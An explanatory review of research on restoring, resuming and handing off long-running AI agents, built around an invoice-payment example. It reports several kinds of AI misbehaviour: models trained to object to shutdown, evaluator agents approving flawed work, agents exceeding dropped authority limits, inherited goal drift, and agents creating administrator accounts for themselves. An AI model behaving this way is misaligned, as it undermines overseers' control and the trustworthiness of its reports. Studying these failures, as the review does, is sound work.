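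Researchers would also need a model that is known to want to keep running, to make sure that the experiment can detect one. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. When shutdown comes up, these models object that it would waste unfinished work and the context they have built up. An agent that cared only about its task could give the same reasons, so researchers would have to compare what the two kinds of model do once the task is complete.

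## Does a restored agent carry on correctly?

A restored agent often doesn't carry on correctly, even when its checkpoint is undamaged and fully restored. In recent tests, restored agents relied on earlier checks of files that had since changed back, repeated finished steps and acted several times on one approval. That is a problem for the second view, which assumes that an agent the finance manager stops today can continue the same work tomorrow.

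Suppose the invoice agent checks a file of 30 payments on day 12, corrects two wrong amounts and notes that the batch has passed. Then the machine fails. The harness restores the agent's notes from after the check, but the newest saved copy of the payment file is from before the corrections. Neither is corrupt, but the agent reads in its notes that the batch has passed and uploads the file with the two wrong amounts.

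In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues call the missing property "execution continuity". It means that everything an agent carries across a restore, including its files, decisions, assumptions and record of past actions, fits a single history that could have happened without the restore. The payment file fails this test because those versions of the file and the agent's notes never existed together. A restore can also bring back a state that did exist but now allows a step no uninterrupted run would permit, such as paying again on an approval the agent has already used.

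### Five ways a faithful restore goes wrong

Wu and colleagues identify five kinds of failure, none of which requires a damaged checkpoint:

1. **Missing state.** An agent validates a settings file and saves a note of this, but the file is on a throwaway machine. After a crash, the harness rebuilds the file from an old template, and the agent uses a version that nobody validated.
2. **Mismatched parts.** A coding agent fixes a security flaw and tests the fix. The restore brings back the conversation from after the test and the code from before the fix, so the agent submits the flawed code as tested.
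3. **A changed world.** An agent saves a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company. The restored agent still has the old list and sends that person more documents.
4. **A different rerun.** An agent runs a random sample of software tests, and one finds a bug. The agent crashes before it records the result. After the restore it draws another sample, misses the bug and releases the software.
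5. **A forgotten effect.** An agent asks a cloud service for a new access key and crashes before it saves the key's identifier. After the restore it asks again. The first key still works, but nobody is keeping track of it.

### How common the failures are

The researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, or 1,735 runs in total. Most of the tasks involved terminal commands, databases or a simulated household. In each run, they picked a checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own recovery function and looked for the five failures. The table groups the systems by what they save.

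| Failure | Framework records (LangGraph, CrewAI) | Project files (Hermes, Cline) | Whole sandbox (E2B) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 90% | 78% | 0% | 67% |
| Mismatched parts | 0% | 70% | 0% | 28% |
| Changed world | 14% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| Different rerun | 73% | 71% | 50% | 68% |
| Forgotten effect | 3% | 2% | 0.3% | 2% |

Saving the whole sandbox eliminated the first two failures, which is a good reason to accept the extra overhead. Saving only the project files helped much less, because Hermes and Cline don't keep the files and the conversation synchronized.

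These figures count mismatches in anything that could change the task's outcome, including ones that a restored agent might notice and fix. Some of the zeros should also be read with care. CrewAI never failed because the world had changed, but only because it saved at the start of each task, before the agent had learned anything that could go out of date.

The 2% figure for forgotten effects matters most to a company whose agent makes payments, but it is almost certainly too low for such an agent, because few of the test tasks had a lasting effect on an outside service. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 small jobs that did: 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to online resources. They made each job fail after the action but before its record was saved.

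When the agent acted before recording the action, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 jobs, typically by repeating the action. Recording first led to errors in 93 jobs, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. The failure came at the worst possible moment every time, so these rates don't predict how often a real agent would pay twice, but they show that changing the order only replaces double payments with missed ones. A write-ahead log avoids both errors, provided the harness checks any unfinished entry with the bank.

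Vague notes also cause trouble, but they are easier to fix. In the runs, the researchers found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them. The most common was "now" (222 uses), followed by "current state". If the invoice agent writes on day 9 that a supplier's bank details are "currently correct", the note will still seem current on day 15. The agent should instead write the date, the account number and who confirmed it.

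### Six properties of a correct resume

Khan tested the frameworks' own resume functions, mostly with simple programs in place of a language model, so the model's behaviour couldn't cause the errors. He set six requirements:

1. **Prefix continuation:** work continues from the last recorded point.
2. **Exactly-once effects:** no external effect happens twice unless somebody deliberately starts a second branch of the work.
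3. **Fork determinism:** if somebody reopens a decision and gives a different answer, the new branch follows the new answer.
4. **Checkpoint validity:** the software refuses to save data that break its own format rules.
5. **Consume-once:** one approval allows one continuation.
6. **Recovery determinism:** two recoveries from identical records make the same choice about what to skip and what to run again.

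A program that explores every state a design can reach found no violations in Khan's reference design across 7.4 million states, so the six requirements are compatible. The frameworks did less well, and the table shows the results for the versions current in July 2026.

| Requirement | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | CrewAI | pydantic-graph | AutoGen AgentChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Holds | Depends on the pattern | Fails | Holds | Not tested |
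| Exactly-once effects | Holds after a pause, fails after a crash | Depends on the pattern | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fork determinism | Fails | Holds | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Checkpoint validity | Fails | Holds | Not tested | Holds | Holds |
| Consume-once | Holds for one answer at a time, fails for simultaneous answers | Holds | Not tested | Holds | Holds |
| Recovery determinism | Holds | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

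LlamaIndex repeats earlier work only in the pattern where its manual warns that it will. CrewAI repeated a finished step in Khan's test, contrary to its manual. The test job had two steps and should have left a counter at 11. It crashed in the second step, and after the restore CrewAI ran the first step again. The counter still ended at 11 because CrewAI had rebuilt it from its starting value, but the first step's external action had happened twice. If that action were a charge to a customer's card, the customer would be charged twice and the job's records would still look correct. A company that tests its own restarts should therefore count the charges at the bank instead of relying on the job's records.

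After a crash in the middle of a step, pydantic-graph repeated no work, but only because it failed to load the file it had saved and so could not resume. The invoice agent would make no double payments, but 560 invoices would be stuck.

LangGraph's most worrying failure is that it follows an old decision after someone has changed it. If the finance manager approves a payment, then reopens the decision and rejects it, LangGraph saves the rejection but follows the earlier approval. Khan reproduced this in all 80 runs with two Claude models, and in a recorded example the agent used its tool a second time based on the old answer. He found the fault in all five LangGraph releases he tested, which spanned about a year.

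These failures are avoidable. DBOS, a durable-execution engine, met every requirement that Khan tested on a similar job. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval, but the difference hardly matters if the manager takes ten minutes to approve.

### One approval, sixteen payments

Suppose the invoice agent prepares a $40,000 payment and pauses for approval. The manager clicks "approve" once. The web page gets no reply and sends the click again, so two servers each receive a copy. If the second copy arrives after the payment step has finished, LangGraph ignores it. If both arrive at about the same time, this happens:

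1. The first server reads the saved state and finds an approval request waiting for an answer.
2. The second server reads the same state and finds the same request.
3. Both servers run the payment step.
4. The saved record shows that somebody has used the approval only after the step finishes.

In Khan's test with two processes, the approved action ran twice in each of the ten repetitions. Neither process reported an error, and the saved state afterwards showed only one run.

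He then varied the number of processes from 2 to 16 and spread their arrival over as much as 25 milliseconds, using two kinds of database. One approval should have produced one action in each of the 400 trials, but the action ran 2,628 times in total. If every process had acted, it would have run 2,640 times. When 16 processes started together, all 16 acted every time.

The risk lasts as long as the approved step does. Khan sent four copies of an approval, varying how long the step took and how far apart the copies arrived. When the step was almost instant, spreading the copies over 100 milliseconds cut the average to 1.6 actions. When the step took two seconds, all four copies acted even when spread over a full second. A payment step that waits for a bank or a language model could easily take two seconds. The fault also appeared between two machines on a slow internet link, where both acted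 in all ten trials with a five-second step.

#### The repair

Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before it runs anything. The database accepts only one claim for each approval, so one process goes ahead and the others get an error. With the repair, the action ran only once in each of the ten repetitions on both databases and in each trial with two machines.

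His first attempt ran the check when LangGraph saved the answer. This failed because LangGraph was saving the answer in the background while the payment step was already running, so the second process got its error after it had acted. The check has to run when a process reads the saved state, before it decides what to do.

The repair is optional because LangGraph uses the same function to read the state before running a job and to let somebody look at it. A manager who only wanted to view a waiting payment could use up its approval, unless the software marked the request as an inspection. The claim also doesn't replace an idempotency key, which is still needed in case of a crash after the bank has sent the money.

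Khan also proves that no software can handle every repeated answer correctly if the messages carry no identifying mark. Suppose a second "yes" arrives for the same approval. It may be an accidental copy, which the software should ignore, or the manager may want to run the step again as a new branch. The message is the same in both cases, so any fixed rule gets one of them wrong. Choosing at random would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. Each answer needs a number or label so the software can tell a repeat from a new request.

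### Restoring the files and the conversation together

Most remedies for missing or mismatched state save more of the agent's state at the same moment. Crab is the clearest success. In its designers' tests, agents restored with Crab always recovered correctly, while those restored from their chat history alone rarely did. According to Khan, Crab also gives the restored agent its earlier model responses so that it doesn't repeat finished actions.

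*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back to an earlier point. The system saves the conversation and the project files at every decision the model makes. When the agent is stuck, it picks one of these points and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation and files to that point and adds the note.

The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. They also removed one part of the system at a time.

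| What happens when the agent is stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| The system restores the conversation and files and adds the note | 87.8% |
| The system restores the files and adds the note, but keeps the full conversation | 65.9% |
| The system restores the conversation and files without a note | 51.2% |
| The system restores the conversation and adds the note, but leaves the files as they are | 43.9% |

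The last row is strong evidence that execution continuity matters in practice, because it measures finished work rather than a potential hazard. Rewinding the conversation without the files gave much worse results than not rewinding at all. Results also fell without a note, which could be because an agent that forgets its failed attempt may repeat it.

Going back can work better than repairing the damage. In one example, an agent fixed a software library correctly, then ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to leave alone. When it carried on, it could only make imitations of the lost files, and it failed the task. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its earlier fixes and finished the task.

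The size of the gain depends partly on the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues built their test set around engineering jobs in which many ordinary operations are hard to undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. An automatic checker also gave the agents feedback whenever they submitted unfinished work, and a company's agent often wouldn't have such a checker.

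AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so the invoice agent could pay suppliers twice. If it rewinds past 30 payments, it loses its memory of making them, but the suppliers still have the money. The note would have to list all 30 payments, and the harness should get that list from the bank instead of relying on the model to remember them.

### Undoing changes to outside services

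Planarian, the system from Guo and colleagues that pairs local snapshots with reversing actions, goes further than AgentRewind by rejecting requests to outside services before they take effect if it has no method for reversing them.

This rule is sound for experiments, but it would prevent the invoice agent from ever paying anyone. The company would have to send payments another way, and a rollback would not undo those payments.

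Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, which is rarely true of a company's ledger. Suppose the agent changes an entry at noon and a bookkeeper corrects it at one o'clock. If the agent rolls back at two, restoring the old value could erase the correction. The tests on a remote database measured speed and didn't include other users.

### Deciding whether to restore at all

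Other researchers accept that some effects will remain after a restore and ask whether restoring still makes sense. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that proposes meeting times in one step and sends the invitations in the next. The first step turns out to have used an outdated calendar. The software can easily rerun that step, but the invitations have already gone out, and they may be for a time that the rerun doesn't propose.

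DART approves a restore point only if it passes four tests:

- The system can identify exactly which piece of work failed.
- That piece had reached a complete stopping point when the system saved it.
- Restoring it would rerun only that piece.
- The rules allow the system to go back past any effects that have happened since.

DART then checks whether later, finished work has used the failed step's output. If so, it refuses the local restore, as it would with the invitations. Otherwise it picks the latest point that passes. DART handled all the test cases of this kind correctly, including one where LangGraph's built-in restore failed, and an audit across five kinds of task found no unsafe restores. However, people have to define the stopping points, dependencies and rules in advance. That is feasible for invoices, which follow a fixed procedure, but much harder for open-ended research.

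When DART refuses a restore, it reruns the whole task, which Yang and colleagues describe as safe but wasteful. For the invoice agent, this could be the most dangerous choice, because the agent has already paid 340 invoices and might pay them again. Stopping and asking the finance manager would be a better fallback.

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a system that looks for the newest checkpoint that current evidence supports, which may not be the newest one it has. The system also checks whether the next action is allowed from there, because an old approval may have expired or a request that seemed to fail may have gone through. If no combination of checkpoint and action qualifies, the agent waits for a person.

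Many systems restore the latest checkpoint. UK AISI's Inspect does this when it retries a failed test, where a bad restart does little harm. But if the invoice agent's notes had contained a supplier's false instruction since day 9, restoring the latest checkpoint would be a mistake, because the newest one without the instruction would be from day 8.

Zhang and Liu show that checking the final result can miss such a mistake. In their tests, a system could restore a rejected version of a file perfectly, repair it afterwards and end with a correct file. That may be harmless for a document, but an agent that emails suppliers between the restart and the repair could do damage that the final file wouldn't reveal. The tests included only 24 file challenges, and the researchers supplied the rules about which checkpoints were acceptable. The results show that software can enforce such rules, but working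 out which checkpoint to trust is still harder.

They also point out that a system that always refuses to continue would never restart unsafely. A fair test therefore needs cases where the agent must resume as well as cases where it must not.

### What to check when the agent wakes

Restoring an agent can't get back money that a supplier won't return, make somebody forget an email, or remove a confidential document from a stranger's computer. Time also passes while the agent is off, so a discount for early payment may have expired. The restored agent has to work around these facts, so it needs information about them.

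The harness should find them out before it gives the model any tool that changes something. For the invoice agent, a sensible order is:

1. **Confirm that the job should resume.** The harness looks for a lasting "stopped" mark and makes sure that no other copy of the agent is running.
2. **Choose the checkpoint.** It takes the newest one that passed its checks and predates any known fault.
3. **Match the files to the notes.** Each "checked" note should carry a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the file does. If the codes differ, the agent repeats the check.
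4. **List what happened outside.** The harness asks the bank for every payment since the checkpoint, reads the mailbox's sent folder and looks for new access keys.
5. **Refresh old facts.** It confirms suppliers' bank details, open orders and replies that arrived during the stop.
6. **Check the approvals.** An approval counts only if it is still valid, covers this exact payment and nobody has used it.
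7. **Tell the model.** Its first message gives the date, the fact of the restore and the list of actions that still stand.

Even with these checks, the model can still plan the rest of the work differently, as it did in half of the runs with E2B's full snapshots. If the harness ties each approval to one supplier, one amount and one invoice, it can let the agent read invoices in another order or reword an email.

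A mismatch doesn't have to stop the whole job. Suppose the bank reports 30 payments since the checkpoint and the harness can match 29 of them to invoices. It can hold back the remaining invoices from the supplier who received the thirtieth payment, refer that payment to the finance manager, and let the agent continue with the other invoices.

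## Does a successor inherit the work?

A successor usually inherits most of the finished work, but it may also inherit its predecessor's mistakes. It can spend a lot of effort working out what the predecessor did. How well it does depends partly on what the predecessor passes on, and a stronger successor seems to need something different from a weaker one.

Suppose the company wants to switch the invoice agent to a newer model on day 12, when 340 invoices are paid, 20 are in dispute and 540 are untouched. The company first has to decide whether to switch in the middle of the job.

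### Finishing on the old version or moving to the new one

For years, companies have had to update software while long jobs are running. They can let each job finish on the version it started on, or move running jobs to the new version. Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, part of the manual for its durable-execution engine, calls these "pinned" and "auto-upgrade" jobs. "Version" here refers to the harness's code, which the company can change without changing the model.

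Pinning is safer for the job, but the company has to keep the old version running until the last pinned job ends. Temporal's *Sunset and garbage collection* calls the old version "draining" until then and "drained" afterwards. An agent that never finishes would keep its old version running forever. Developers could move it by hand to a newer version and pin it there, but Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* warns that they would face the same problem at the next update.

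How a company introduces the new version determines which of these options it has.

| Method | How it works | Running jobs | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | Replaces the old version machine by machine | Move to the new version, with little control over when | Slow |
| Blue-green | Runs two versions side by side and directs jobs between them | Should normally move | Immediate for new jobs |
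| Rainbow | Runs as many versions as necessary | Can finish where they started | Immediate for new jobs |

With the last two methods, the company can also try the new version on a small share of new jobs. Suppose it sends 10 of 200 new jobs, or 5%, to the new version. If a fault affects one job in five, the chance that at least one of the 10 shows it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it affects one job in a hundred, the chance is under 10%. A trial release is therefore much more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. With 30-day jobs, it may also take a month to reveal a fault that appears only near the end.

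Rolling back sends new jobs to the old version, but it doesn't repair jobs that have already started on the faulty one. Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* recommends different repairs depending on the damage. If a job is still running and its state is intact, developers can move it to a corrected version. If its state has recently become corrupted, they move it and also rewind it to its latest task. If the job has already ended, they can rerun it from the start, though they may have to compensate separately for some of its effects, which for the invoice agent would mean asking suppliers for money back.

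#### Why an old log can fail on new code

Moving a running job is harder if the engine recovers by replaying a log, because the new code has to request the same steps in the same order as the old code did. Jones (2026), in *Safe deployments with Temporal Worker Versioning on Kubernetes*, shows what happens when it doesn't. A research agent makes a plan, carries out three research steps and waits for permission to write its summary. While it waits, the developer releases a version that checks the facts after each step. The new code then replays the log:

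1. The code requests the plan, and the log contains a plan.
2. The code requests research step 1, and the log contains step 1.
3. The code requests a fact check, but the next entry in the log is step 2.

The engine can't match the request to the log, so the job stops with an error that pinning would have avoided. The developer could rewind the job to before the mismatch, but would then have to pay for the later model calls again. The developer could also patch the code so that older jobs skip the fact check, but somebody would have to maintain both paths until the last old job finishes.

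For jobs that last weeks or months, Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* describes a compromise in which the job periodically closes its log and restarts with a short record of its state, such as the requests still waiting. The new version can take over at that point because it has no old log to replay. Temporal recommends this for AI agents that run for weeks. The invoice agent could restart between payment batches, when no payment is waiting for confirmation.

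Jones points out that a sleeping agent doesn't detect a new version until something wakes it. If the invoice agent is waiting for a supplier, the company has to either keep the old version available until the reply arrives or wake the agent sooner.

#### Changing the model

The model can change even when the harness is pinned, so the company also has to request a fixed model version instead of an alias. That works only until the provider retires the version.

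Changing only the model need not cause a replay error, because the log already holds the old model's answers. The job continues smoothly, but the new model made none of the earlier decisions. What it needs from the old model is a separate problem.

### Handoff notes and progress files

Anthropic distinguishes two ways to continue when an agent's context fills up. In compaction, the harness summarises the older part of the conversation and the same agent continues. In a context reset, a fresh agent starts with an empty context and a structured handoff containing the state of the work and the next steps. A reset prevents the new agent from continuing a muddled conversation, but the agent loses any information missing from the handoff unless it can find it elsewhere.

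AI Engineer's notes from its 2026 European conference describe the files in one of Anthropic's harnesses for building software. An initial agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each with a flag showing whether it passes its tests. The harness also keeps an environment setup script, a progress file and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. The engineers wrote the feature list in JSON, a rigid data format, partly because their models were less likely to overwrite it.

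In a later Anthropic harness, the agents communicate by writing files for one another. Before each stage, the agent that writes the code and the agent that evaluates it agree on what counts as done. For one stage of a game-making program, they set 27 criteria. The engineers separated the two roles because agents tended to praise their own work. Even the separate evaluator sometimes found a real problem and then justified approving the work anyway, until the engineers had adjusted its instructions several times.

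A successor should therefore know who marked a task as done. For the invoice agent, "paid" should mean that the bank has confirmed the payment, and "dispute settled" should mean that the supplier has agreed in writing.

### The cost of rediscovery

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much work a successor has to repeat when it doesn't know what its predecessor did. They had a Qwen model start 75 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted it at 181 points, each after its first edit to the code, its first test result, or its first edit following a failed test. At each point they saved the files and gave them to each of three successors: the same Qwen model, a Gemma model and a Devstral model.

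Each successor took over under four conditions: with the files alone, or with the files plus the predecessor's full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note. There were 2,172 runs in total. In the table, effort is the median number of actions and tool results per run.

| What the successor received | Qwen: solved | Effort | Gemma: solved | Effort | Devstral: solved | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
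| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 42.5% | 49 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Files and full log | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 | 44.2% | 33 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Files and structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 43.6% | 39 | 44.8% | 125 |

Information about the predecessor's work cut the successor's effort by 20% to 59% and the total text it had to process by 42% to 63%. These figures exclude the work of writing the notes. The gains in solved tasks were smaller and less consistent. The full log helped all three successors, but the notes brought a statistically significant gain only for Devstral.

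The notes also helped successors leave good work alone. At 61 of the interruption points, the predecessor had already fixed the problem. Devstral failed the task in 23% of these cases when it had only the files, and in 2% when it also had a summary. An invoice agent that didn't know which disputes its predecessor had settled might similarly reopen them.

#### What the structured note contains

Software fills in half of the note's 14 fields from the files and logs, and a model writes the rest.

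| Filled in by software | Written by a model |
|---|---|
| Whether the code has changed | Its understanding of the problem |
| Source files that changed | Work completed |
| Other files left behind | Evidence observed |
| Outcome of checks since the latest change | Failures and error messages |
| Latest check that the predecessor ran | Remaining uncertainty |
| Evidence from that check | What may need undoing |
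| Whether the task still needs work | Recommended next action |

This division seems sensible for other work too. In the invoice case, software could list the paid invoices from the bank's records, and the model could explain why a supplier disputes a delivery.

No format was best in every case. In one repair, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note included the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. In another, the structured note left the test result unclear and the successor using it failed, while those with the full log or the summary succeeded. The first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with the full log, compared with about 10,000 with the summary or the structured note. A log containing a month of supplier emails would be much longer.

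KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the notes as history, "not ground truth", and to check important claims against the files. Some successors still trusted a wrong interpretation and continued down a dead end.

### When the successor is stronger or weaker

KC and Budathoki used models of roughly similar size. A company that replaces a struggling agent will often choose a stronger model, and may switch back to a cheaper one after the hard part. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested switches in both directions, between weaker and stronger models, in 58,000 runs on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

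They measured how much of the difference in quality the handoff recovered:

(R − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak).

R is the share of tasks solved after the handoff, and the other two terms are the shares that the weaker and stronger models each solve alone. A score of 100% means the pair did as well as the stronger model.

| What the successor received | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
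|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Files and the predecessor's summary | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Files and the successor's own summary of the history | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Files only | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The stronger models did best without the history, and the weaker ones did worst without it. A good history can help a weaker model, while a poor one seems to mislead a stronger model. KC and Budathoki's results fit this pattern, since Devstral solved the fewest tasks from the files alone and gained the most from Qwen's log.

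#### When it is cheaper to start again

On the tasks where Haiku handed over to Opus with its full history, Haiku alone would have solved 60.7% and Opus alone 79.2%. The pair solved 69.2%. The recovery is therefore

(69.2 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7) = 8.5 / 18.5 ≈ 46%.

The published figure is 47% because the researchers averaged the scores from seven handoff points.

Handing Haiku's work to Opus cost $1.61 per task, including $0.18 already spent on Haiku. Abandoning that work and having Opus start again cost $0.90 in total and gave better results. The $0.18 is spent either way, so the user is choosing between about $1.43 to continue and $0.72 to restart. Continuing cost more largely because Opus had to process Haiku's long history in call after call.

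With the GPT models, the handoff cost $0.36 per task and solved 67.5% of tasks, while restarting cost $0.51 and solved 83.7%. Over 100 tasks, restarting would cost $15 more and solve about 16 more, or roughly 93 cents per extra solution, which seems well worth paying for most software work.

The invoice agent can't restart in this sense, because its successor can't discard 340 payments. But the company could discard the predecessor's reasoning about a dispute and have a stronger successor read the original emails.

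The best choice also depends on when important information arrives. In conversations where users revealed their requirements gradually, handing over from Haiku to Opus with the full history recovered 86% of the difference, probably because Opus had taken over by the time the last requirements arrived. On hard web searches, the GPT pair recovered 96%, though restarting was still cheaper. Disputes with suppliers are more like the gradual conversations than like a software repair, so a stronger successor may do well there even with its predecessor's history.

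Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once under each condition, and the costs depend on the providers' prices. The reversal between stronger and weaker successors is still fairly convincing, since it appeared in both model families.

#### Inherited habits

*The Handoff Tax* doesn't establish why a weaker model's history hurts its successor. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through sequences of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. They found a similar pattern even when they compared only histories with the same successes and failures, so the weaker model's mistakes may not fully explain the effect.

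Successors tended to copy how their predecessors worked. On shopping tasks, a small Qwen model normally used short search queries. After it inherited a larger Qwen model's history, it wrote more detailed queries and, in one example, bought the right product instead of the wrong one. When the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, it mentioned its budget and checked its work less often.

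Summaries weakened these habits. When the larger model took over from the smaller, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with summaries. When the smaller model took over, summaries cut its success rate from 28.6% to 14.7%. Telling a successor about the change of model may do little to break the habits. When Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, its success rate rose by only about one percentage point.

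If a job switches models several times, Choi and colleagues recommend summarising only the weaker model's part of the history before a stronger model takes over. This requires the harness to record which model wrote what. That record also seems useful for tracing mistakes.

### Does the agent's memory survive?

An agent that runs for months usually stores facts outside its context, and when its model is replaced, the new model has to use what the old one wrote. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model turned 48 invented histories into free-form notes and into records with a fixed schema, where every fact follows a set pattern such as "project A, deadline, Friday". Both models then answered questions from their own stores and each other's.

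| Memory | Model that answered | Correct with its own store | Correct with the other model's store | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 |

The fixed-schema records transferred almost perfectly, but the value of the notes depended on which model had written them. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 64.5%. Llama therefore did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen did worse with Llama's, which an average of the two results would have hidden.

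A successor can't restore a fact from the notes alone if its predecessor left it out. When Goyal and Ray had the new model rewrite the notes without the original history, it never reached 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did because it ran out of output space each time. The company should keep the original emails and logs, subject to privacy rules, and check that the new model can process them.

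The search system can fail too. Many agents find old text by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. When Goyal and Ray upgraded the model that produces embeddings and rebuilt the whole index, accuracy rose by 11.90 points. When they rebuilt half of it, accuracy rose by only 4.96 points, and the software reported no error.

These figures come from small models, invented histories and a schema designed for exactly the facts in the test, so they don't show that fixed schemas are always better. A schema for invoices would hold amounts and dates reliably, but might have no place for a supplier's offer to drop its complaint if the company apologises. The invoice agent needs structured records for payments and written notes for disputes.

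### What else passes to the successor

#### Limits and permissions

A handoff can preserve the task but lose the limits on it. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete and tells the agent not to act until told to. The summary leaves out that restriction and describes the task as deleting unwanted emails. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails.

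*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of them. But the summaries dropped rules about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The invoice agent's successor would probably learn that it should pay 540 more invoices, but it might not learn that it should never pay a new bank account without a phone call.

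The harm comes from leaving out the limits on an agent's authority when shortening the context, not from the shortening itself. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never overstepped those limits when the summary included them, but did so in 87% of cases when it left them out. The company should therefore give the successor the original rules directly, not the predecessor's account of them.

The same loss can happen in long-term memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes "authority collapse", in which an agent merging its old notes keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. The paper cites a study that found this in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, a note that a supplier has requested payment to a new account could become a note that the supplier has a new account. Labelling each stored memory with its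 authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping active approvals in a separate store that the agent can't modify, and checking that an agent never passes on more authority than it has. If the predecessor could pay up to $5,000 without approval, it shouldn't be able to give its successor a limit of $10,000. The company may want to start an untested successor with a lower limit and its own credentials, and revoke the predecessor's credentials at the handoff.

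#### Finished work and promises

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether successors respect what has already happened. In one group of tasks, a predecessor had updated the address on an order, and the successor had to handle the remaining requests and report the order's state. The paper compared a structured record of the work with an equally long excerpt from the recent transcript.

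In 19 of these tasks, both versions plainly stated that the update was complete. Together, six models repeated the update in two of 114 attempts with the structured record and in none with the transcript. Two cases are too few to count against structured records, but they show that a clear note doesn't always prevent a repeat. Repeating an address change is harmless, but for payments the company still needs the idempotency keys and the rule that each invoice number can be paid only once.

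Across 739 invented tasks, structured records raised average scores for five of the six models. The best model, GPT-5.4, met about 93% of the requirements on average with the structured record, but it met every requirement in only 52% of tasks. It met every requirement in 58% of tasks with the complete history, and in 85% when the researchers gave it the correct current state directly. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out the current state from the history.

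Promises are a hard case because they may exist only in an email. A supplier who has been told to expect payment by Friday will still expect it after the company changes models. For each promise, the handoff should record who received it, its exact wording, the deadline and whether the predecessor had authority to make it. If the predecessor lacked authority, the successor should refer the promise to the finance manager before breaking or repeating it.

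#### Mistakes and unsanctioned aims

A successor can inherit a goal that nobody gave it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had models manage a simulated investment fund. The models were told to maximise profit, but messages they received along the way pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. Working alone for 30 steps, the newer models stuck to profit almost perfectly, but the older GPT-4o-mini drifted towards favouring low emissions.

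The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason at length, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift across all versions of the experiment.

In one longer version, several successors invested new money correctly but didn't sell the unsuitable shares their predecessor had bought. The invoice agent's successor could similarly make every new payment correctly but leave a fraudulent weekly payment in place. A company should check what the predecessor left running, including schedules, helpers and accounts, as well as what the successor does. OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts for themselves in July, and a successor in the same environment could have inherited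 them.

The experiment doesn't show that the first model was trying to pass on its goal. The successors may simply have continued a pattern, much as the shopping agents copied search habits. The experiment also used models from 2025 or earlier, and the effect varied a good deal in a second setting, an imaginary emergency room. Still, the result is a reason to test a successor on the history it will inherit, because a model that behaves well with a blank history may not do so after twelve days of another agent's work.

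### How far to trust inherited claims

A successor should check each claim in its predecessor's notes in proportion to the harm that would follow if the claim were wrong. Trusting everything would carry over every mistake in the notes, while checking everything would repeat the work they were meant to save.

| What the successor inherits | What it should do before relying on it |
|---|---|
| "Invoice 341 is paid" | Check the bank's records |
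| "The supplier's bank account has changed" | Confirm it with the supplier through a known phone number |
| "The manager approved this" | Find the approval in the protected store and check what it covers |
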